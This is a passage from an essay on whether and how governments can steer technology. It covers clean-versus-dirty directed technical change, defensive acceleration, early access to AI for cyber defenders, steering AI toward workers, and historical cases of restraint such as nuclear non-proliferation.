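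Suppose a clean technology is half as productive as its rival and improves by 5 per cent a year while the rival does not improve. It catches up when 1.05^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14 years. Now suppose the government waits ten years, during which the rival improves by 5 per cent a year and the clean technology does not improve. The rival is then 2 × 1.05^10, or about 3.3, times as productive, and catching up takes about 24 years from the start of the policy. Counting the wait, the clean technology catches up after 34 years instead of 14, so a ten-year delay adds twenty years. The subsidy must also be larger. At ε = 3, the government must make the profits from clean research almost five times as large to attract scientists, compared with two and a half times without the delay.

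The rival technology does not improve in the example because all the scientists have left it, as they do in the model. If some stayed and the rival kept improving by 2 per cent a year, the clean technology would take about 24 years to catch up, even without the wait. If the rival kept improving by 5 per cent a year, the clean technology would never catch up.

This gives some support to Drago's sense of urgency. If assistive AI needs a push, that push will have to be larger the longer companies spend improving the alternative.

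### How well clean energy replaces dirty energy

Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate ε. They thought it should be high, since electricity is useful wherever it comes from, provided people can store and transport it efficiently. Other economists have since tried to measure it.

*Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs* (Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte, 2017) uses data from 26 countries for 1995 to 2009 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. Comparing each country's electricity generation with its clean and dirty generating capacity gives an elasticity of about 2. The estimate is close to 3 for industries outside the energy sector, which can switch between electricity and burning fuel themselves. Both estimates are in the range where temporary policy support is enough.

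The study's main estimate for electricity, 1.8, is uncertain. Its reported statistics imply a rough 95 per cent interval from just above 1 to almost 9, so weak substitution remains possible. The study's other methods gave similar central values, several of them much more precise. The study also counted nuclear and hydroelectric plants as clean, and these made up most of the clean capacity in those years. A nuclear plant runs at night and in still weather, so the result may not apply well to solar panels and wind turbines. The study also assumed that technical progress favours neither clean nor dirty energy, although the theory is about progress that favours one of them.

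Earlier studies disagreed more widely. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite one estimate of 1.6 for the energy sector, just above the threshold for strong substitutes, and another of about 0.5 for electricity, which would make clean and dirty power complements. They also report that some economists doubt whether anyone can measure the elasticity in the 2012 model, because it covers all clean and dirty production, not only fuels.

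Wiskich (2023) points out that the few estimates don't support values as high as those in the 2012 calculations. He notes that detailed models of power systems show almost perfect substitution in the long run, but only while wind and solar supply less than about half of the electricity. Operators can turn down a gas plant when the wind blows, but a grid without gas plants needs some other way to get through a calm evening. Stöckl and Zerrahn (2023), in *Substituting Clean for Dirty Energy*, used a detailed power system model to study higher shares of clean power than any that exist today. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?* (2024) lets the elasticity vary with the share of clean inputs.

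The newest estimates come from data on individual firms and have been between 2 and 3. Jo (2025), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy with Biased Technical Change*, studied French manufacturers and found that technical change had mostly favoured dirty energy, with a recent shift towards clean technologies. This fits the prediction that inventors keep improving whichever technology is ahead until something changes their incentives. Policy appears to be able to change them. In the lecture *Green Innovation*, Hémous (2024), one of the economists behind the 2012 model, reports mounting evidence that innovation responds to policy.

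The value of ε for energy is therefore most likely around 2 or 3. That is probably high enough for temporary help to work, but too low for the 30-year transition that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated at ε = 10.

### Whether the model fits a general-purpose technology

The profit formula could describe any two technologies that do the same job, in energy or elsewhere, so the first question about a general-purpose technology is whether a substitute exists. If it doesn't, A_c is zero, and so is the profit from improving it. A subsidy multiplies that profit, so it stays zero. Solar panels were expensive for decades, but they existed and worked. The model explains how a government can help a weak technology catch up, but not how anyone gets the first version.

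Governments sometimes pay for the first version of a technology. Drago mentions the space race, in which the United States developed the means of reaching the Moon when nobody had them and there was no market for them. But those engineers knew what they were trying to build, and a government that wants a safer replacement for a general-purpose technology may not know what to build.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a world with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. This is the closest their paper comes to a technology without a substitute. Subsidies for cleaner machines still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent, because a cleaner version of a dirty machine doesn't replace the dirty technology and research never moves away from it for good. The subsidies also slow growth by drawing scientists away from raising productivity.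 The AI equivalent would be paying for research that makes existing systems safer. On this reasoning, such research can work without a rival technology, but it would need public money indefinitely.

General-purpose technologies also complement much of the rest of the economy, but this doesn't by itself mean that only an end to growth can prevent a disaster. That conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between the dangerous technology and its proposed replacement, and applies when those two are complements. Electricity is more valuable when there are more motors and lamps, whether it comes from coal or the sun, yet solar power can still replace coal power. Similarly, AI may become more valuable as firms collect more data and build more robots, but a safer kind of AI that did the same tasks could still be a strong substitute for the dangerous kind.

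Paying for a complement, however, can increase the use of the technology people are worried about. AI's demand for electricity is an example. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a government that invests in renewable power and a company that decides how capable to make its AI. If the value of AI grows at least as fast as its energy needs, the new clean power can lead the company to expand its AI while still using fossil power.

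Two kinds of AI would also have more in common than coal plants and solar panels. The 2012 model assumes that better dirty machines do not help scientists who work on clean ones. Assistive and autonomous AI could run on the same chips and learn from the same data, and much of the research could serve both. This overlap would let the safer kind start from a higher level but make it harder for that kind to get ahead. If half of each year's 5 per cent improvement also benefited the rival, the catch-up in the earlier example would take about 29 years instead of 14. A government also needs to know which research to subsidise. It can call a power plant clean if it emits no carbon dioxide, but it has no similarly simple test for whether research will help workers or replace them.

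Timing may be an even larger difference. Carbon dioxide does its damage gradually, so a clean technology that takes several decades to replace the dirty one can still prevent most of the harm. If the danger from AI came mainly from the first system above some level of ability, a substitute developed after that system would be too late, even if everyone switched to it.

A great advantage of substitution over restraint is that nobody has to persuade anyone to switch if the safer technology becomes the better one. The rivalry that Barnett and colleagues expect to defeat restraint would then work in favour of substitution. In the working-paper version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second country and find that regulation in the richer North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if the two inputs are sufficiently substitutable.

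### Whether AI needs redirecting

Joshua Gans, an economist who has co-written two books on AI, accepts that people choose the direction of technology but doubts that AI is going in the wrong direction. Acemoglu and Johnson worry in their book about "so-so automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Self-checkout machines, for example, mostly transfer the cashier's work to the customer. Acemoglu and Johnson expect more of this from AI, because people are already good at most of what they do and much of their skill comes from experience that algorithms can't easily capture.

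In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans thinks this depends on two assumptions that are probably false. The first is that AI will raise productivity only slightly. He replies that coding assistants had already raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50 per cent and that AI had reduced errors in many medical applications. Because adopting AI is difficult and often means reorganising a business, he expects firms to do it only when the gains are large. The second assumption is that managers take a short-term view and undervalue what their workers know. Gans has seen no evidence of this, and he cites one of Acemoglu and Johnson's own examples against it. AI experts once said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet demand for radiologists has grown since 2016.

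Gans is probably right that the gains from AI can be large, but his argument about adoption doesn't fully answer the worry. A self-checkout machine can be profitable for a shop that saves on wages, even if customers do as much work as the cashier did. A firm's willingness to pay for a machine shows that the firm gains, but society may gain much less. The example of radiologists also fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view quite well, since they use it to show that people and machines often do better together. Large productivity gains would weaken the complaint that automation is wasteful, but they wouldn't ensure that workers share in them. They would also make AI that replaces workers more profitable, and so harder to compete with.

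Gans sides with Acemoglu and Johnson, against Barnett and colleagues, on the more basic question of whether competition forces businesses to automate. Businesses often claim that it does. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that firms in countries where workers have more power have made different choices and still compete in world markets, and Gans finds this compelling. But this evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation, which left plenty of work that only people could do.

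### Doubts about building a safer rival

Some people who work on AI safety doubt the strategy of developing a safer but less competitive technology to replace a dangerous one. They think its supporters overestimate how much influence anyone has over the course of technology, and believe in the strategy partly because it is pleasant to believe in. If a technology is dangerous because it is so useful to whoever adopts it, a slightly worse alternative doesn't remove the temptation to use the dangerous one. These critics would rather reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or regulate the technology.

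The doubters don't deny that substitutes sometimes solve a problem. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones, which helped elephants, but the main reason for the switch was that plastic was far cheaper. The doubters suspect that most successes are like this and that deliberate policy contributed little. They also question whether renewable energy is a success yet, since by their figure solar power supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's energy. Others reply that renewables already supplied about 40 per cent of the European Union's electricity. Both figures can be true, because electricity is only part of the energy people use, and most cars, ships and furnaces burn fuel directly.

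Directed technical change offers a better reply than either percentage. A technology that is less competitive today may become competitive later, and a subsidy is meant to support it until then. Even if only competitive substitutes succeed, that is no objection to subsidizing one that isn't competitive yet. Doubters can still ask for proof that the subsidies made the difference, which a model can't provide.

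They also make a more modest claim, that the same effort would achieve more if it went into safeguards, defences or regulation. Whether this is true depends largely on how far behind the safer technology starts. If it starts at half its rival's productivity and improves by 5 per cent a year, it needs about 14 years to catch up, even if the rival does not improve. If it starts at a tenth, it needs about 47 years, and the world would have to rely on safeguards for most of that time anyway.

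## The view that a general-purpose technology can be steered from within

Some people think governments and funders can steer a general-purpose technology even without a safer rival to it, because they can influence which of its many designs and uses come first. They can speed up the tools that protect people or reward some applications more than others.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of the idea "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The name is short for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralization or differential. He was answering a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of speeding up technology in general. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade does great harm. But he thinks the world puts too much effort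 into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not correct this.

Buterin wants more work on four kinds of defence. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, give better fortifications and the satellite network Starlink as examples of physical defence, and new vaccine platforms as an example of defence against disease. The third kind protects computers, and the fourth helps people judge information.

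Nielsen's notes help explain why the market neglects such work. Nielsen thinks companies quickly make a product safer when its dangers are obvious and fall on the customer. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never really recovered from its early crashes, and other manufacturers learned from them to build much safer aircraft. Companies do much less about a danger that falls on strangers, builds up slowly or is hard to measure. They rarely lose sales because a product makes a pandemic slightly more likely, so somebody other than the customer has to pay for the defence.

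Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. In the same interview, he contrasts island powers with the Mongolian steppe. He thinks island powers tend towards freedom and trade because the sea protects them, while people on the steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The comparison is a little too simple, since Britain was safe on its island and still conquered a large part of the world. But it is plausible that people who feel safe from attack are less willing to accept a ruler who promises protection.

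In the 2024 interview he rejected slowing or pausing AI. By January 2025, Bitcoinist reported, he thought that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and that accelerating good technologies would not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later*, he wanted legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became acute.

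Delaying a danger reduces how much faster researchers must work to have a defence ready in time. Suppose the defence needs ten years of work at today's pace and the danger is due in five. Researchers must then work twice as fast. If a pause delays the danger by two years without slowing the defence, about 1.4 times as fast is enough. However, *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Buterin considered a brake on AI hopeless. If he is right, being ready in time depends almost entirely on speeding up the defence.

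### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies began to try something similar in 2026, when their models became good enough at hacking to worry them. OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group at first. It plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so that defenders can use a capable model before attackers have one as good. This order matters because the same skill at finding flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them.

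Suppose defenders with early access to a model repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. About half of the flaws (0.8^3) are left after three months, and about a quarter after six. But a repair protects only the users who install it. If half of users install the repairs, attackers who get the model after six months will still find, on average, about 63 per cent of the original flaws open. The number of users who have installed the repairs by the time attackers catch up is therefore a better measure of such a programme than the number of flaws the model finds.

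Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he argues that if AI can prove very hard theorems, it can also prove that a program is secure. Such a proof would be defensive because it helps the program's owner and gives an attacker nothing to exploit. He admits that "secure" is hard to define. A definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important, and a proof gives no protection against what the definition leaves out. Old programs would also stay vulnerable until somebody verified or replaced them.

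A defence invented early still has to be adopted, and new encryption has spread slowly. The US standards agency published its first codes designed to resist quantum computers in 2024. In late 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies joined the US government in urging everyone to switch to such codes quickly. Funders had got the order of invention right, but many users had not yet installed the new codes.

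Early access also requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects strongly to a much larger version of this idea. By his account, the blogger Scott Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which safety-minded AI companies build very powerful AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan to get there first, because both rely on the good side accelerating. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage.

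Wide distribution works well for vaccines or proofs of security, which do little harm in anyone's hands. It is harder with a model that finds flaws, because attackers get the model too. A company that limits such a model to a few defenders for some months can't fully avoid concentrating power.

### Rewarding applications that help workers

Besides defending against what a technology might destroy, a government may care about whom the technology makes richer. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find in *Steering Technological Progress* that whether an innovation is good for workers depends on whether it makes labour more useful or replaces it, how poor the affected workers are, and how large a part labour plays in making the goods concerned. A government can use these factors to decide what to subsidise and what to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz apply them to a tax on robots, among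 other cases.

This view depends mainly on redistribution having a cost. If a government could move money from winners to losers for free, it should let companies adopt whatever raises output most and then compensate the workers who lose out.

Suppose that one kind of AI automates work, so that owners gain $16 billion and workers lose $6 billion. Another kind assists workers, who gain $4 billion while owners gain $2 billion. Automation adds $10 billion in total and assistance only $6 billion. If no money is lost in redistribution, the government can choose automation and move $10 billion from the owners to the workers. The workers end up $4 billion better off, as they would with assistance, and the owners keep $6 billion instead of $2 billion. But if half of the money is lost through administration, tax avoidance and weaker incentives, delivering $10 billion to the workers costs the owners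 $20 billion and leaves them $4 billion worse off. The owners would then do better with assistance, and the workers would do equally well. In this example, assistance becomes the better choice once more than about 29 per cent of the money is lost.

Steering also depends on labour still being worth something. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, as technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but beyond a certain point its benefits decline and the government should rely more on redistribution. Steering should then aim increasingly at making people's lives better and less at making their work more productive. If AI eventually does nearly every job more cheaply than a person, as Barnett and colleagues expect, rewarding helpful applications is a policy for the years before that happens, though those years could still matter a great deal to the people working then.

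### How AI affects the race between clean and dirty energy

A general-purpose technology also changes the competition between the technologies that use it, because some can make better use of it than others. Andres, Dugoua and Dumas (2022), in *Directed technological change and general purpose technologies*, studied this by adding AI to the 2012 model of clean and dirty machines. In their version, a successful scientist improves a machine by

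γ + β × G

Here γ is the fixed improvement from the original model, G is the stock of knowledge in the general-purpose technology, and β is how well the field can absorb that knowledge. β can differ between clean and dirty technology.

An early lead matters less if AI makes each success large enough. Whichever field the scientists all join can then overtake the other, so either outcome can be stable. Which one occurs depends on what scientists expect one another to do, and a government can influence those expectations by committing to one field.

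The table shows how much one success must improve a clean machine, under their formula, before scientists could settle on clean research. The calculation keeps the earlier values, α = 1/3 and ε = 3, and assumes all research succeeds.

| Quality of clean machines at the start, relative to dirty | Improvement needed if both fields gain equally from AI | Improvement needed if a success improves dirty machines by only 5% |
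|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 15% |
| 50% | 1,500% | 107% |

A general-purpose technology can fairly easily decide a close race between other technologies, especially if the one that is behind makes better use of it. It is much less likely to change the outcome when one technology is far behind.

To find out whether clean or dirty technologies absorb AI better, Andres and colleagues studied about 2.5 million inventions in electricity and transport from 1990 to 2018, counting all patents on the same invention as one. They measured how much each invention drew on AI by the percentage of its citations that went to AI patents. After adjusting for the year and the number of citations, this percentage was 304 per cent higher for clean inventions than for dirty ones, or about four times as high. Among inventions by the same firm it was still 213 per cent higher, so the difference is not only due to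 better firms working on clean energy.

These differences are large in relative terms, but the average energy invention gave only about 0.3 per cent of its citations to AI. The gap also shrinks to 85 per cent when the comparison includes only granted patents that applicants filed in the United States, Europe and Japan, with further adjustments for quality. In electricity, the difference in AI citations is no longer statistically significant once the study adjusts for quality, so the evidence is stronger for transport. The categories are also rough. The study counts a robotic cleaning device as a clean transport invention, and a valve for a gas regulator, which gives two-thirds of its citations to AI, as a dirty invention.

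Citations also don't show whether AI made clean technology cheaper or whether anyone used the inventions. The study doesn't test a policy, so it is better evidence that AI suits some fields more than others than that a government can choose which fields benefit. AI can also help companies find oil and gas, which could keep dirty technology attractive for longer. Firms with many earlier energy patents tended to draw less on AI, so funders may do better to support newcomers. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) finds that how far and how fast a policy can redirect research depends on how knowledge passes between technologies and how easily one technology replaces another.

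### What military buyers did for computing

Governments have influenced general-purpose technologies before, most obviously by buying them. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan argued that American military research and procurement were major sources of several such technologies, including computers and semiconductors. He thought they would have developed more slowly without military support.

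The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, is a good test of this view. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild invented it separately in 1958 and 1959. It beat two other approaches to making electronics smaller that the US armed forces had been funding. The Army was funding small modules that engineers stacked together, and the Air Force was funding "molecular electronics", which was meant to eliminate separate components.

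The government then became the chip's main customer. According to figures compiled by the economist John Tilton, the military bought essentially all integrated circuits in 1962, when they cost about $50 each. By 1968 the price was a little over $2, and the military share had fallen to 37 per cent. Early buyers needed circuits for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, where weight and reliability mattered far more than price. Their orders let manufacturers gain experience before ordinary customers could afford the chips.

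Military buyers mostly accelerated the chip. Two people had invented it within months of each other, and makers of computers and hearing aids would have wanted it anyway. For some years, the alternative would have been separate transistors that workers wired together. The buyers did redirect effort toward particular qualities, such as small size and resistance to heat and vibration. Civilian customers also wanted many of these qualities, so companies had no reason to change course when the military share of sales fell. The government would have found it much harder to keep them making something that only it wanted. The case contains no example of a government holding back a dangerous use of computing, since the armed forces were paying for missiles.

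### Who controls the machine tool

Machine tools are better evidence that a government can change a design. After the Second World War, engineers worked on several ways to automate tools such as lathes and milling machines. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble compares two of these methods. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which it then repeated. With numerical control, someone in an office turned the drawing of the part into numerical instructions for the machine to follow.

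The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, and MIT demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. When manufacturers showed little interest, the Air Force bought over a hundred machines for its contractors. Record-playback never got comparable support. Noble thinks efficiency alone doesn't explain this. Managers and officers also liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office.

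Automatic machine tools would have come without the Air Force, which probably only brought them sooner. But it changed how people programmed them, and so how much control machinists had over their work. Record-playback was a real alternative way to program them, since companies had built working versions in the 1940s.

It is less clear that record-playback was as good as numerical control. The Air Force needed aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could hardly cut by hand accurately enough to record, so numerical control had a real technical advantage for those parts. Record-playback might have worked well and cost less for many simpler jobs, but the Air Force was not buying for small workshops. The case therefore supports the claim that designs are open to choice, though less fully than Noble suggests.

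The choice was also temporary. In the 1970s cheap microprocessors made it possible to build computers into machine tools, and machinists could again write or correct programs at the machine where managers let them. A government that steers a general-purpose technology this way may influence it for a couple of decades. It may also, like the Air Force, use that influence for purposes the affected workers would never have chosen.

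### Technologies that are hard to classify

The Air Force at least knew what it wanted to buy. A funder who wants to speed up defence first has to know what defence is, and Nielsen shows how difficult this can be. He gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree:

- The ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons threatens devastation, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking first.
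- A missile shield protects a country, but it may also make that country more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation.
- A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, or it might give companies and governments more influence over people's minds.
- A vaccine protects whoever gets it, but an attacker who is already immune could spread the disease among people who are not.
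- Altering the climate deliberately might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Fashion also affects what people count as protective. In 2002, when many people were worried about nanotechnology, Bostrom counted superintelligence as protective. Nielsen suspects that few people would do so today, and he wonders how much the change depends on which danger people happen to be talking about.

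A funder who is usually right can still do more harm than good. Suppose a funder trying to choose protective technologies is right 70 per cent of the time. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the funder helps on balance (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). If a mistake does three times as much harm, the funder does net harm (0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2).

But some technologies are easier to judge than others. Nielsen himself thinks it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, citing flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety as clear cases. Sandbrink et al. conclude that it is sometimes possible to anticipate a technology's effects and to change its timing. A funder can begin with the clear cases and leave aside unclear ones such as missile shields. Nielsen also recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds, and suggests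 that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help.

Some of his examples also support steering from within. He thinks the effect of brain-computer interfaces may depend on choices that developers make now, such as who owns them, how secure they are and whether open versions exist. A vaccine becomes a weapon only if some people can't get it, so a funder can require that it be available to everyone. In these cases a funder has to judge a particular design and the terms on which people get it, which is easier than judging a whole technology for all time. This approach doesn't help with the missile shield, because the shield's effect depends on how a rival reacts, and a better design could make the rival more afraid.

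### Whether officials know enough

Choosing applications for their effect on workers may be harder still. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues against trying in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. Even inventors often don't know what their inventions will be used for. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses a few years later and called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now carry telephone calls, read bar codes and help surgeons operate.

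To discourage a "so-so" technology such as the self-checkout machine, officials would have to predict whether it will help workers or replace them. They would also have to predict how much it will raise productivity, which economists find hard to measure even afterwards, and whether a more productive firm, or its suppliers and customers, will then hire more people. Finally, they would need to know which later inventions the technology will lead to.

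EIG's best example is the automatic telephone exchange. It replaced many operators when operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Many of them were less likely to be working years later or ended up in worse-paid occupations. But younger women found other work without a large fall in wages, and the automatic exchanges led to the digital ones that telecommunications now depends on. EIG is glad the government did not stop automatic exchanges, and would rather help displaced workers move to new jobs.

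This is a strong argument against banning an application because of its expected effect on jobs, but a weaker one against funding applications that look helpful. A government wastes some money if it wrongly funds a teaching assistant for schools, but it may lose the inventions that would have followed if it wrongly bans an automatic exchange. The military backed the wrong ways to make electronics smaller and still got the chip, because it was willing to buy whatever worked.

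EIG accepts that governments shape technology through research funding, citing the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines. It says the crucial difference is that nobody who reviews a grant application asks how the technology will affect the demand for labour. But this describes current practice and doesn't show that asking would do harm. Governments also already affect how firms choose between workers and machines. An American firm pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on the cost of software that does the same job. Officials could tax the two more equally without predicting the effect of any particular product.

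EIG also objects that large companies would end up writing the rules. Few firms can afford to train the most capable models, and those firms know far more about AI than the officials who would regulate them. Vague goals make this worse because a company can present almost any rule that hurts its smaller rivals as good for workers. The machine tool case gives this worry some support, since numerical control suited the Air Force and its big contractors, and small workshops had to wait for cheaper machines.

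Simple, general measures are harder for a company to shape in its favour than rules about which kinds of AI model are acceptable. Officials can make a tax change that applies to every employer without consulting an AI company about its products. Subsidies attract lobbyists too, but a government can offer a prize for a result, such as a cheap test for any new virus, and let anyone compete for it. Prizes work best when officials can state the result they want and check whether they got it. They can often do this for a defence against a known danger, but much less often for a general aim such as making AI good for workers.

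## The view that a technology can be held back without a substitute

Subsidies and prizes can speed up a protective technology, but they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Some people think that governments, scientists and the public can hold back a valuable technology even when nothing replaces it, and that they already do so fairly often. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues this against people who fear AI but think slowing it is hopeless. She finds it odd that they will spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismiss coordination among researchers as too ambitious.

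### How often people hold back

Grace lists technologies that people have developed or used much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Penicillin treats strep infections, but so many people still died that it was hardly a full substitute for a vaccine.

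She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. A huge reward doesn't always attract inventors quickly. But nobody was holding penicillin back on purpose, so the vaccine is the better example of restraint.

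According to Grace, people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as unlimited. They count a delay that can't last forever as no delay, and a rule that won't stop every project as worthless. She adds that nobody has a reason to build a machine that will probably destroy its builders, however powerful it is. This holds only if the builders believe the machine will probably destroy them. As she acknowledges, they may be wrong about the danger, or may care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harm.

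Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected many more cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, even after an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist far better than those that were never built. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they often assume it would never have worked.

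Many of the technologies Maas cites had substitutes, though. A state with ordinary hydrogen bombs has little use for death dust or a ten-gigaton bomb, and long-range missiles could do the work of a nuclear-powered bomber. In other cases the motive is doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. The cases that matter most here are those in which people gave up a technology that nothing else could replace.

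### What an imperfect ban achieves

As Nielsen argued, a ban or public opposition can hold a technology back without stopping everyone. Suppose 20 groups can build a dangerous technology, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. A ban that they can still break might cut each group's chance to 0.2 per cent.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of builders after 10 years | 3.7 | 0.4 |
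| Average number of builders after 50 years | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Chance that there are none after 10 years | 2% | 67% |
| Chance that there are none after 50 years | Almost zero | 14% |

If the danger grows with the number of owners, as it does with most weapons, this ban is a great success even after 50 years. If a single builder is enough for a catastrophe, as Bostrom worried about machines that copy themselves, the ban has probably failed by then. Even so, it raises the average wait for the first builder from about 3 years to about 25, and somebody may find a defence in that time.

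### Nuclear weapons

Determinists rely heavily on the example of nuclear weapons, because nothing else comes near their power and many states wanted them. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it could. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) collects this and dozens of other forecasts. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

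A month later, Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). These totals included the four countries that already had the bomb. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton, who had been fairly optimistic four years earlier, thought there could be 32 nuclear powers by 1995.

The actual number of nuclear-armed states in 1975 was at most seven, counting India, which had exploded a device but called it peaceful. Of McNamara's eight countries, China and, by most accounts, Israel had weapons within the decade. India and South Africa built theirs later, and South Africa then dismantled its six bombs. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, up from four in 1963.

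Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong by focusing on which countries could build a bomb and paying too little attention to which ones wanted to. If he is right, part of the gap between forecast and outcome was not due to restraint. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he said the spread would happen "unless we are successful". A partial test ban followed that year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The forecast may have been too high, or the treaties may have prevented it from coming true. American intelligence agencies were less alarmed, and in 1966 they named only India as able to become a nuclear power within the next several years.

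A better test of Barnett and colleagues' argument is whether countries built nuclear weapons after their rivals did, as it implies they would. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described chains in which one country's bomb might lead its neighbours to build their own. One chain ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to the Arab states, and another linked Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Of the 22 countries they named, three have nuclear weapons today: India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan did follow India, but Egypt has not built a bomb even though neighbouring Israel has been nuclear-armed for over half a century. Japan has not built one either, though China has had nuclear weapons for longer than Israel.

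Some of this restraint was forced. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries have about 12,187 warheads between them, far fewer than at the peak in the 1980s. But about 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

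A secret programme can also get a long way before anyone notices, even though a nuclear test is hard to hide. American intelligence expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and in 1963 the CIA thought China would not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 1966. China tested a uranium bomb in 1964.

### When an alliance replaces an arsenal

Japan and West Germany wanted above all to be safe from attack. No other weapon could replace the bomb for that purpose, but the United States promised to defend them, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons, and that promise could take the bomb's place. A substitute for a technology can therefore be an institution that does the job people wanted the technology for, even if it works differently.

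Narang (2014) explains in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that a nuclear guarantee can discourage enemies from threatening an ally and reassure the ally that it doesn't need its own bomb. Reassurance is harder. Healey thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. Britain and France had an American guarantee through NATO but built their own weapons anyway, because they doubted that the United States would risk New York to save London or Paris.

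Statistical studies disagree about how well guarantees work. Some of the studies Narang reviews found that allies of a nuclear power were less likely to acquire a bomb but not clearly less likely to try. Others found that allies were more likely to start a programme or get a bomb. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics with a study of South Korea and concludes that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Narang's own analysis of defence pacts from 1950 to 2001 links precise treaties and close military cooperation to lower defence spending by the ally and fewer attempts to build a bomb.

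One reason for the disagreement may be that guarantees tend to go to countries in danger. Suppose a threatened country has a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb, and a guarantee cuts this to 20 per cent. A safe country has a 5 per cent chance and gets no guarantee. Countries with guarantees will then be four times as likely to build a bomb as countries without them, even though the guarantee halved the risk. A study has to measure the threat well to avoid concluding that guarantees raise the risk, and threats are hard to measure.

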